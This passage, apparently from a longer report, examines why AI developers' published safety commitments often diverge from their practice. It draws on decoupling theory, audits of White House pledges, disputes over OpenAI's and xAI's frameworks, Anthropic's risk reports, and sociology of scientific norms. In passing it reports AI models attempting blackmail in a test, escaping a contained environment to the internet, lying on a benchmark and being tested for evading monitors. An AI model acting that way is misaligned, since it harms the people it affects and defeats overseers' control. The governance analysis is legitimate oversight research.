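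According to Smith, what a company discloses also depends heavily on whether good news for the company is good news for its rivals. A company gains by announcing technical progress that will discourage rivals, but loses by revealing something that will help them, such as strong demand for a product they could also sell. By this reasoning, a developer should be happy to publish a record benchmark score but reluctant to publish the training method behind it, and the large developers' reports largely fit this pattern. The result also suggests that companies would find it easier to share safety methods that revealed little about how to build a more capable model.

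Finally, the simple argument assumes that everyone ranks quality the same way. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when products have several qualities and customers want different things, a company may keep quiet even if disclosure is free and its product is good. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) makes a similar argument about companies that don't know what their audience wants. For example, a bias test result that reassures one group of customers may strike another as political meddling. The interviewee who mentioned the political climate seems to have had this problem in mind.

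These models are worse at explaining why anyone volunteers bad news. Smith notes that ordinary companies announce bad earnings more often than the theory predicts, possibly because they want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits over delays. Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in a test is a comparable case. A company that expects to release many AI models may accept some embarrassment over one if customers, regulators or its own staff will believe what it reports about the next.

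### Documents that nobody reads

Leaving a model undocumented can be reasonable if nobody will use the documentation. Among the producers in the 2026 survey, 28.2% said that low demand always or often kept them from documenting fully, and more than half felt at least sometimes that the model didn't need documentation. A participant in the study by Heger and colleagues wanted to be sure, before making the effort, that someone would use the documentation.

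The case against requiring full documentation is strong for obscure models. If a card takes 40 minutes to write and saves each reader five minutes, it needs eight readers to make up for the time spent writing it. About 97% of the models on Hugging Face have 100 downloads or fewer, and many of these are experiments, duplicates or homework that no stranger will ever run. A norm that demands nine sections for each of them would waste a lot of time, and people who notice this may take the norm less seriously for models where documentation matters.

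Evidence that documentation improves decisions is limited. Winecoff and Bogen found little that directly linked it to better governance. In one experiment they describe, data scientists who had a datasheet were more likely to raise ethical concerns about a dataset without being asked. But participants without one often recognized similar concerns when the researcher asked, and both groups had trouble turning their concerns into a plan.

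One reply is that counting readers' minutes ignores the people a model affects, and that avoiding one misdiagnosis is worth more than saving a great many minutes. Low demand may also result from bad documentation, since people who have opened a dozen empty cards will stop looking. And writing documentation can help the author even if nobody reads it, as some participants in the datasheet exercise found when the questions made them think about their other datasets.

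The most practical objection is that producers can't tell in advance which models will matter. Someone may build on an obscure model, and others may build on the result, until a popular product depends on data that nobody described. By then, the original author may have moved on or forgotten the details. Winecoff and Bogen report that reconstructing them is slow and prone to error.

A short record at release may be more reasonable than a full card for every upload. Whoever uploads a model already knows which data and base model went into it and what it was meant to do, and can write that down in a few minutes. Testing for limitations takes much more work and could wait until people start using the model. Large developers don't have this reason to wait, since they know before launch that many people will use their models.

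## Formal adoption without change in practice

Cost can explain why a developer doesn't test a model or describe its limits, but not why it would first publish a policy promising to do so. Sociologists who study organizations have a theory about this, based on the idea that having a policy brings its own rewards.

### Meyer and Rowan's argument

John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out the theory in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Their argument runs roughly as follows.

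1. People share ideas about what a proper organization looks like. They expect a modern company to have a personnel department, a safety program and audited accounts, and they rarely ask for proof that these things work.
2. An organization that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy. Investors, customers and governments are readier to deal with it, whether or not the structures improve its work.
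3. The expected structures often fit the work badly. They cost money, they are too general for any particular workplace, and different audiences want incompatible things.
4. An organization that enforced them strictly would therefore become less efficient, while one that abandoned them would lose its legitimacy.
5. So it keeps the structures and lets daily work continue separately.

Meyer and Rowan called this separation decoupling. It lasts only while nobody looks closely, so they expected decoupled organizations to keep their goals vague, avoid inspection and rely on a general assumption of good faith. Decoupling does not require anyone to lie, because the people who write a policy may believe in it completely and those who ignore it may never have read it.

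The third step is the most open to challenge. If a structure helps the work, an organization has no reason to separate it from the work. Red-teaming that catches embarrassing failures before customers do is useful to the developer, so the theory applies better to practices that mainly protect other people. The article was also a theoretical essay, so later researchers had to find out how often organizations behave this way.

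### Laws and audits

The sociologist Lauren Edelman applied the idea to law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but said little about what an employer had to do to comply. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) used a survey of 346 organizations to trace how employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and written rules, visible signs of effort. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that judges came to accept such structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they reduced discrimination, and that employers had in effect helped to decide what the law required of them.

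Inspection doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditing spread rapidly in Britain in the 1980s and 1990s. Auditors can seldom examine the work itself, so they examine the organization's own system for checking it, and good records may satisfy them even if the work is poor. Power also worried about the opposite failure, in which audits do change the work, but only because people start doing whatever is easiest to audit.

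In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished policy-practice decoupling, in which an organization adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out, from means-ends decoupling, in which it carries out a policy that doesn't achieve its purpose. They argued that the second kind was becoming more common. As outsiders demand more evidence, ignoring a policy gets riskier, so organizations carry out more policies whose benefits nobody has established, especially where results are hard to measure. If Bromley and Powell are right, pressure on AI companies will reduce the number of missing safety reports but increase the number that are complete and still don't tell readers what they need to know.

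### How the predictions differ from those of cost

Decoupling and cost lead to different expectations about who adopts a policy and what happens next.

| Question | If cost is the main obstacle | If decoupling is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Who adopts a policy? | Developers that can afford to carry it out | Most developers under public pressure |
| How does conduct change afterwards? | It improves as the work gets cheaper | It stays much the same while policies multiply |
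| Where is the gap widest? | Where the work is most expensive | Where outsiders can see the policy but not the work |

The two explanations overlap, because organizations decouple partly to avoid costs. Work that outsiders can't see also tends to be expensive, so a large gap between endorsement and practice in red-teaming is consistent with both. Cheap tasks that outsiders can't see and expensive tasks that they can see are more informative, because only decoupling predicts a wide gap for the first and only cost predicts one for the second.

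Twelve frontier developers published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to a report by more than 100 experts that Brittney Gallagher cites in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. But many of these frameworks require little of the companies that wrote them, which is a separate problem from companies ignoring their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company could follow such a framework fully and still omit most of what those industries consider necessary.

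### Sixteen companies and their White House pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues carried out the most systematic test of company pledges so far. They used the wording of the eight 2023 commitments to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which they applied to the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They counted only information that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

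The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
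| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

(The last row has two figures because Palantir scores zero in one part of the study and full marks in another. The top score is inflated, since companies that make no audio or images got credit automatically.)

The individual indicators look even more like decoupling. All 16 companies had joined an information-sharing forum, but only seven belonged to one that demonstrably shared information about risks, and only two had arranged to share non-public information with the government. All 16 reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. All had promised red-teaming, but Wang and colleagues found evidence of internal red-teaming at seven companies and external red-teaming at eight. They found evidence that two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had covered every promised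 risk area.

However, as in other audits, a zero here shows only that public evidence is missing. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the pledges didn't oblige companies to publish proof of compliance. Decoupling theory predicts the low scores for red-teaming and for protecting weights, but the method would also produce them if companies kept their promises without publishing evidence.

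The commitment on rewards for reporting flaws avoids this difficulty. A reward scheme is useless unless outsiders know about it, so a company with no visible scheme for its AI systems probably has none. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment. That is good evidence of broken promises, but it doesn't fit the prediction that companies will keep the promises outsiders can check. Perhaps companies also need to expect that someone will check. Wang and colleagues describe their analysis of the pledges as the first comprehensive one, so for well over a year the companies had little reason to expect detailed scrutiny.

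Cost could explain much of the variation between companies. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes Google, Microsoft and Amazon, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. These six are also among the companies best able to pay for the work. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices suited the pledges better from the start, in which case those companies may have promised what they were already doing.

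This study can't rule out that possibility because it has no scores from before July 2023. Decoupling theory claims that a company's conduct stays the same after it adopts a policy, and one set of scores can't confirm or refute that.

Some of the low scores also reflect badly designed pledges. Companies that mostly don't develop models promised to protect model weights. Others promised to "protect children" without saying what would suffice. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company did other things that worked against them. Vague wording also let companies grade themselves generously. Meta counted publishing material about its models as keeping its promise to share information with companies and governments. Salesforce cited its bug bounty program without specifying that it covered AI. Edelman had found employers doing much the same with civil rights law, treating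 something they already had as meeting an unclear duty.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements, including those of the California law, which also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The framework covers four categories of severe risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

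OpenAI says it will estimate these risks "where appropriate and practicable" using tiers. It defines three tiers for every category except manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. In the loss-of-control category, a Tier 1 model can finish complex tasks but isn't close to the level of human experts. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably show whether it is evading human control.

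The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks companies' safety promises, then looked for the tiers in OpenAI's system cards. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the group found none for GPT-5.6 preview (released in June), GPT-5.6 (July) or GPT-6 Astra (September), and alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. The missing loss-of-control tier was especially awkward because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment and reached the internet.

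OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. A spokesperson said that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of the company's approach to severe risks, and that the new document explains how OpenAI's practices align with regulations. OpenAI had used the older framework to rate Astra "Critical", the top category, for cybersecurity.

OpenAI had already described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, in the same words, when it announced the new framework on May 28, before the complaint. OpenAI also promises less than the Midas Project's allegation implies. It undertakes to publish "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting", which doesn't expressly include a tier for each model. It may have assigned tiers and recorded them without making them public.

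Readers would still have learned something from the tiers. They can work out the one for cybersecurity themselves, since "Critical" under the old framework and Tier 3 under the new one both describe a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The tier for loss of control is harder to work out because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that risk as such. OpenAI's system card for Astra has about 50 pages on alignment and on how well people can monitor the model, including tests of whether it respects restrictions or evades a monitor. These pages give readers evidence about loss of control, but not OpenAI's judgment of which tier the model belongs in.

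Effort is a poor explanation for leaving that judgment out, since naming a tier after 50 pages of tests would take one sentence. OpenAI may have hesitated to make a statement with legal consequences, or the staff who write system cards may work from the Preparedness Framework and think little about the newer document. The second possibility is close to what Meyer and Rowan described, because OpenAI would have one document for regulators and another that guides its work.

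But in their account daily work does not follow the formal rules, whereas OpenAI's working policy is itself demanding. OpenAI says the "Critical" rating requires stronger safeguards. The company has also taken steps that a company wanting only the appearance of safety would avoid. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that its new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Parks (2026) reports in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* that in late September OpenAI scrapped the release of a newer Astra model, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization.

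Constantin also reports that OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework after Astra neared the critical threshold for cybersecurity. A company might do this because it has learned what the policy lacks, or because the existing rules have become inconvenient. Only comparing the old and new requirements could show which reason applied.

### The wording behind GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. At that level of risk, the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

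*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the watchdog had misread it. In the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI stated that the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability.

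| | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | High cybersecurity risk | High cybersecurity risk and long-range autonomy |
| Did GPT-5.3-Codex need them? | Yes | No, because it lacks the autonomy |
| What an outsider must check | The published risk rating | A judgment based on indirect tests |

OpenAI's reading makes compliance with the rule much harder to verify. The company conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

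Critics also rejected the claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, says Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. She points out that OpenAI first announces the "associated safeguards" in its safety report, then acknowledges on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

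OpenAI may have been right about what it had meant, but it published the clarification with the model that the rule would otherwise have restricted. Edelman's employers could blame Congress for unclear wording, but OpenAI wrote the policy, interpreted it, ran the tests and decided that the model passed. It could have avoided most of the suspicion by correcting the text a month earlier, before anyone knew which model would benefit.

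A more precise rule can make a breach obvious. According to Gallagher, xAI adopted a framework in August 2025 under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just within the limit, but it is hard to see why a model that lies 49% of the time should be much less worrying than one that lies 51%.

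Strict thresholds also put pressure on the people who decide whether a model has crossed them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have meant a commercially disastrous slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. In February 2026 the company dropped its core promise to pause development if it couldn't meet the safety requirements.

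### A published report that may have understated a speed-up

Means-ends decoupling is harder to recognize because the organization has done what it promised. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The August 2026 edition was 186 pages long, and Anthropic gave a fuller private version to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

One part of the report concerns AI systems that speed up the development of their successors. Anthropic treats progress at twice the pace seen before AI began to accelerate research as an early warning. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its models had not reached that threshold, though it was less confident of this than before. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public wording with the private version.

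| Source | Had the pace doubled? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report | Research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private version | Central estimate just below 2, and more likely too high than too low, but exceeding 2 "seems plausible" |
| METR, using a leading indicator from the private version | A factor of 1.97 |

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. If they had, the public report understated the speed-up. METR thought that describing the speed-up as "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

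Anthropic followed its policy by publishing the report and allowing an outside review. But an early warning is meant to alert people in time, and someone who read the public report in August would have thought that the threshold had not yet been reached. METR's review came on November 5, almost three months later.

At most, this is a mild case of means-ends decoupling. A factor of 1.97 is below 2, and Anthropic told the public that its confidence had fallen. Nobody can measure the speed-up precisely. When METR assessed Anthropic's progress as of October, most of METR's team put the pace at about twice the earlier rate, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. With that much uncertainty, a company can honestly report being above or below a threshold of 2. Bromley and Powell expected means-ends decoupling in such conditions, where an organization can easily document its procedures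 but not their results.

The outside review has a similar weakness. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Brinsa quotes METR's warning that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but considered the details commercially sensitive. Power's concern about audits applies here because the public can see that a review took place and what it concluded, but can't judge the evidence. Unlike the empty audits Power feared, though, METR's review challenged the company on an important point.

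### When a formal policy becomes real

Decoupling is easy to allege afterwards. If a company ignores its policy, a critic can call that policy-practice decoupling, and if it follows the policy and something still goes wrong, the critic can call that means-ends decoupling. If the company rewrites the policy, the critic can say the old one was for show. The theory explains these outcomes only if someone states in advance what would count against it.

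A gap between policy and practice may also be a mistake. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that the filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on conversations with its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious thing in the report. The lapse meets the definition of policy-practice decoupling because the company had a stated safeguard and didn't apply it. But Meyer and Rowan expected organizations to avoid scrutiny, and Anthropic published the lapse itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), had been skeptical of such reports and changed his mind because the company revealed alarming things that it didn't have to.

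Organizations sometimes come to follow policies they first adopted for appearances. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes a government agency in a post-Communist country that at first only pretended to use a formal budgeting method. To keep up the pretense, it hired people trained in the method. They believed in it, and as they gained influence, the agency began to actually use it. AI companies have hired many safety researchers who might have a similar effect. An observer who saw such a company doing little to follow its policy in the first year could easily mistake an early stage for a permanent condition.

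METR's earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report suggests that outside pressure can speed up change in practice. METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. By May, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with an updated review. Anthropic would have little reason to rework the argument if the report were purely ceremonial.

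Repeated measurements would help most to distinguish an empty policy from one too new to have changed practice. If Wang and colleagues scored the same 16 companies again on the same 30 indicators, rising scores would suggest that companies were acting on their pledges, while flat scores would support decoupling. They would also need to score companies that never signed, for comparison. Suppose signatories rose from 40% to 55% over two years and similar non-signatories rose from 30% to 45%. Both groups improved by 15 points, so the pledge probably had no effect.

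The sacrifices a company makes for its policy are also evidence of whether it follows that policy. Canceled launches, spending on monitoring, and staff with the authority to block a release are difficult to fake, and OpenAI's scrapped model is stronger evidence than any statement about its values. But a single cancellation could have commercial motives. The evidence would be more convincing if the company had stated its threshold before the tests and then applied it to several models, including some it badly wanted to sell.

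An unannounced inspection of work that outsiders normally can't see would be the best test of why companies get low public scores. Inspectors could choose a few red-teaming claims at random and ask for the dated records behind them. If these records were as good as those for claims the company expected to defend, secrecy would explain the low scores better than decoupling. If companies had thorough records only where they expected questions, that would support Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling. If limited resources were the reason, companies would have done the tasks that take little time or money and skipped the others, whether or not anyone was likely to look.

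## How norms spread and decay in a research community

Decoupling happens inside one organization, between the people who write a policy and the people who do the work. But researchers also learn what is acceptable from colleagues and rivals elsewhere, and a whole field can praise a rule that most of its members break. Sociologists have studied this in science since the 1940s and have disagreed about whether scientists' ideals guide their conduct or mainly help them defend it.

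### Norms and counter-norms

Robert Merton's *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) lists four norms that scientists regard as binding. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal standards, whoever makes it. "Communism", Merton's term for common ownership of discoveries, means scientists must publish what they find and keep only the credit. Disinterestedness means putting knowledge ahead of personal gain, and organized skepticism means testing claims before accepting them. People who ask machine-learning researchers for datasheets and code are mostly appealing to common ownership and skepticism.

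Merton knew that scientists broke these norms. In the First World War, scientists on both sides accused their enemies of bias, dishonesty and incompetence because of their nationality. Merton argued that even these accusations presupposed universalism, since national bias is disgraceful only to people who think science should be free of it. He thought that comments about Henry Cavendish, who left important discoveries unpublished, likewise presupposed a norm of sharing results. People admired Cavendish's talent, but the novelist Aldous Huxley also found such a man "selfish and anti-social".

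Merton treated scientists' indignation at a colleague's breach as evidence that a norm exists. By the same reasoning, the complaints about GPT-4.1's missing system card would be evidence of a reporting norm, but many of the people who complain about missing safety reports are journalists, campaigners and former employees. Their criticism shows that they expect developers to publish these reports, but it doesn't show that developers expect this of each other.

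Ian Mitroff found that scientists who studied the moon rocks appealed to norms like Merton's but also defended the opposite behavior as good for science. For *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), he followed 42 of the most prestigious of these scientists for three and a half years. AIP's archive record, *Ian I. Mitroff interviews with lunar scientists* (2008), gives the number of interviews as 271.

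| Norm | Counter-norm | How scientists defend the counter-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the claim, not the person | Rely on people whose work has proved sound | It saves time and gives more weight to able researchers |
| Share findings openly | Keep findings secret for a while | It prevents disputes over who was first and leaves time for checking |
| Stay emotionally neutral | Commit strongly to your own ideas | It carries people through long and disappointing projects |

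Mitroff concluded that science needs both norms and counter-norms. The Seoul commitments similarly combine public reporting with permission to withhold risky details. A developer that publishes nothing about its red-teaming may therefore be following a counter-norm of secrecy rather than ignoring the norm of disclosure, at least where the findings are dangerous.

### Norms as a way of defending yourself

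Michael Mulkay, in *Norms and ideology in science* (1976), doubted that either set of rules governs what scientists do. He argued that a community has established a norm only if it regularly rewards people for following it, and scientists earn rewards by producing findings that others can use. Readers can tell very little from a published paper about how its authors behaved during the research, so they can't reward openness or punish secrecy. Mulkay concluded that scientists have a stock of respectable principles and pick whichever suits their interests at the time.

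His example is the discovery of pulsars. When radio astronomers at Cambridge published it in 1968, competing groups accused them of delaying the news and releasing too little data for others to follow up. The Cambridge astronomers replied that they had needed time to check the results, that a young research student deserved protection for a first achievement, and that the press might have misrepresented the discovery. Some denied any delay. Six years later, two members of the group received a Nobel Prize based partly on the discovery, so the accusations evidently did them little harm.

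OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and Google delayed its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their reasons look much like the Cambridge replies, since neither company rejected the idea of safety reports. Outsiders could test Mulkay's interpretation by checking whether a company sticks to its principle when doing so is inconvenient. OpenAI has stuck to its principle fairly consistently for its Pro models but not for fine-tuned ones.

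Mulkay also thought scientists presented their norms to politicians selectively. He drew on histories of American science in which researchers told the government that their high standards made outside supervision unnecessary, and won generous funding with unusually few controls on how they spent it. The comparison with AI companies' pledges to the White House is only an analogy, because the companies were not asking for research money and there is no public record of what they privately hoped the pledges would prevent.

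Mulkay's point about rewards is easier to check in machine learning. Reviewers can now see whether a paper links to its code and take that into account, and code sharing has risen steeply. They still can't tell from a paper how carefully its authors looked for harmful uses of their method. If Mulkay was right, we would expect researchers to neglect that search until others can see and reward it.

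### What scientists say about themselves and each other

Anderson, Martinson and De Vries (2007), in *Normative dissonance in science*, surveyed 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. They measured how far the scientists agreed with Merton's norms, how far they followed them, and how far they thought other scientists did, according to BITSS's *How closely do we conform to Merton's norms?*

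Most of the scientists subscribed to the ideals, but they reported falling short of them and said other scientists fell much further short. As *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?* summarizes the result, respondents on average saw their colleagues as closer to the counter-norms of secrecy, favoritism, self-interest and dogmatism than to Merton's ideals. Scientists who described their fields as competitive reported more counter-normative behavior. Anderson and her co-authors called the mismatch between ideals and behavior a persistent source of stress.

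The link with competition is suggestive, but both measures come from the same respondents. Someone who has just lost a grant to a rival may describe the field as competitive and the rival as selfish, whatever the field is really like.

Kardash and Edwards found the same contrast in a smaller study of 63 undergraduate science interns and their faculty mentors, which Gilmore (2024) quotes in *Adherence to norms and counter-norms*. The mentors rated Merton's norms as ideals more highly than the interns did, yet believed that scientists' real behavior reflected the counter-norms more. Experience apparently hadn't made the mentors give up the ideals.

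Researchers don't always endorse scientific norms strongly. *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, a 2024 survey, found that only small majorities showed a commitment to common ownership, universalism and organized skepticism. A small majority also thought researchers should change their interests to get funding, which is hard to reconcile with disinterestedness. A study of the gap between ideals and conduct therefore has to first measure how strongly researchers hold those ideals.

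Anderson's results may not carry over to machine learning. Her respondents were publicly funded and worked mostly on health, while many machine-learning researchers work for companies or alongside people who do. The questions were also about broad ideals, and a person can believe in openness without thinking that every model needs a model card. The 2026 survey of Hugging Face producers by Ajibode and colleagues covered the producers' own documentation and the rules they would welcome, which comes close to two of the three measures. It did not cover what producers believe other producers do.

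The third measure matters because, on Bicchieri's theory, a developer that believes its rivals don't publish safety documentation may stop publishing its own, even if that belief is wrong.

### Misjudging what others think and do

Psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for cases where most members of a group privately hold one view but wrongly believe that most of the others disagree. Suppose 80 of 100 developers think model cards should describe limitations, but each of them believes only 40 do. Many will keep quiet and write thin cards, and everyone who reads those cards will become more confident that other developers don't care.

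People can misjudge others' conduct as well as their opinions, and they can overrate their own conduct. Each row of the invented results below shows what a survey of 100 developers would find if the explanation on the left were true. The last column comes from an audit of the developers' cards.

| Explanation | Think cards should describe limitations | Average guess of how many others think so | Say their own cards do | Average guess of how many others' cards do | Cards that do |
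|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers underestimate others' support | 80 | 40 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Developers see the situation accurately | 80 | 80 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Developers underestimate others' conduct | 80 | 80 | 55 | 25 | 55 |
| Developers exaggerate their own conduct | 80 | 80 | 55 | 25 | 25 |

A survey with Anderson's three measures would miss the second and last columns of figures. It couldn't distinguish underestimated support from an accurate view, because both rows give 80, 25 and 25. It also couldn't distinguish developers who think too badly of their colleagues from developers who think too well of themselves, because both rows give 80, 55 and 25.

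Self-flattery is a serious rival explanation for Anderson's findings. Neuroscience News reports a survey with more than 11,000 responses in which 44% of researchers said they followed good research practice better than their colleagues, 55% said about the same, and only 1% said worse. Gossip could also make misconduct seem more common than it is, since a dozen people in a department may all remember one colleague's misconduct.

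There is some evidence that social scientists do underestimate how many of their colleagues follow open science practices. *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences* asked researchers in several disciplines to guess how many of their colleagues post data or code online. The guesses were consistently lower than the share of respondents who said they had done so. However, the survey compared guesses about what colleagues do with whether respondents had ever done it, and people who share data may be more willing to answer such a survey. Both would make the guesses look too low.

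Researchers seem to misread each other's motives too. *Beliefs about social dynamics and open science* (Thomas et al., 2025) found that people's own reasons for sharing manuscripts and materials differed from the reasons they attributed to others. How competitive or hierarchical researchers thought their field was didn't predict their attitudes to open science. This held both among volunteers, nearly all of whom were enthusiastic about open science, and in a more representative sample. Researchers in competitive fields may therefore approve of sharing as much as anyone else, whether or not they do it.

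Machine learning already has the audits that the biomedical survey lacked, but it still needs an anonymous survey with the other four questions, given to the people whose model cards were audited. The results could also show the reverse of the usual explanation. Developers may privately consider model cards a waste of time but believe that everyone else takes them seriously. In that case, public endorsement would be high, the cards would be thin, and telling developers what their peers really think would make matters worse.

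### When one person's choice decides the outcome

A widely approved practice might not spread even if everyone knew exactly what the others were doing. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows this with a model in which people choose between two actions, such as joining a riot or staying out. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will.

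Suppose 100 developers are deciding whether to publish model cards, and each will publish once a certain number of others have. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one developer at each. The developer with threshold 0 publishes first, which prompts the developer with threshold 1 to publish, and so on until all 100 have published.

If the second developer's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first developer still publishes a card, but everyone else is waiting for at least two and sees only one. Adoption stops at one developer, although only one of the 100 thresholds has changed.

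To find the outcome for any group, let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the share who have acted by time *t*. Everyone whose threshold is at or below that share acts next, so *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)). The process stops when the share no longer changes. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and the formula shows how much their spread affects the outcome.

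| Thresholds of the 100 developers | Average threshold | Final number of adopters |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, … 99 | 49.5 | 100 |
| The same, with 1 changed to 2 | 49.51 | 1 |
| 1 for everyone | 1 | 0 |
| Bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 | 25 | About 4 |
| Bell curve with a standard deviation of 13 | 25 | Practically all |

The third row comes from Macy and Evtushenko (2020), *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. Everyone in this group badly wants to act, but nobody will go first. Granovetter warned against inferring people's attitudes from their group's behavior, and an auditor who found one model card among 100 models could easily make this mistake. The developers might be indifferent to model cards, or they might all write them if one more colleague were willing to start.

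The model can also describe decay, though Granovetter's simple version doesn't let people stop once they have started. Suppose all 100 developers, with thresholds from 0 to 99, publish cards, and the one with threshold 50 permanently stops. The developer with threshold 99 now sees only 98 others publishing and stops too. The developer with threshold 98 then sees only 97 others and stops, and this continues until only the 50 developers with thresholds from 0 to 49 remain. If the developer with threshold 0 had quit instead, everyone would have stopped, but if it had been the one with threshold 99, nobody else would have.

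Real people are less rigid, so Macy and Evtushenko replaced the fixed threshold with a probability. They found that a little randomness in individual decisions made the group's behavior more predictable. In their model, the chance of acting is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*m*(*T* − *L*))), where *T* is a person's threshold and *L* is the current level of adoption, both in percent, and a smaller *m* means more randomness. At their setting of *m* = 0.2, a developer with threshold 2 has about a 45% chance of publishing when only one other has. In the group where the process stopped at one adopter, two developers have that threshold, so there is a 70% chance that at least one of them publishes in the next round, which can restart the process.

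This effect was stronger in larger groups, which is a reason to treat the two main populations of AI developers differently. Hugging Face has so many uploaders that one person's decision hardly matters. There are only a dozen or so frontier developers, and one of them could plausibly start a shift toward or away from safety documentation.

Nobody has measured developers' thresholds, so for now the model is only a possible explanation. It also requires people to see what others do, so it suits system cards better than red-teaming. A better test would record the order in which companies started or stopped publishing a given kind of result. If they were responding to each other, changes should cluster soon after a prominent company changed its practice, and the companies that watch it most closely should be the first to follow.

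### From campaign to habit

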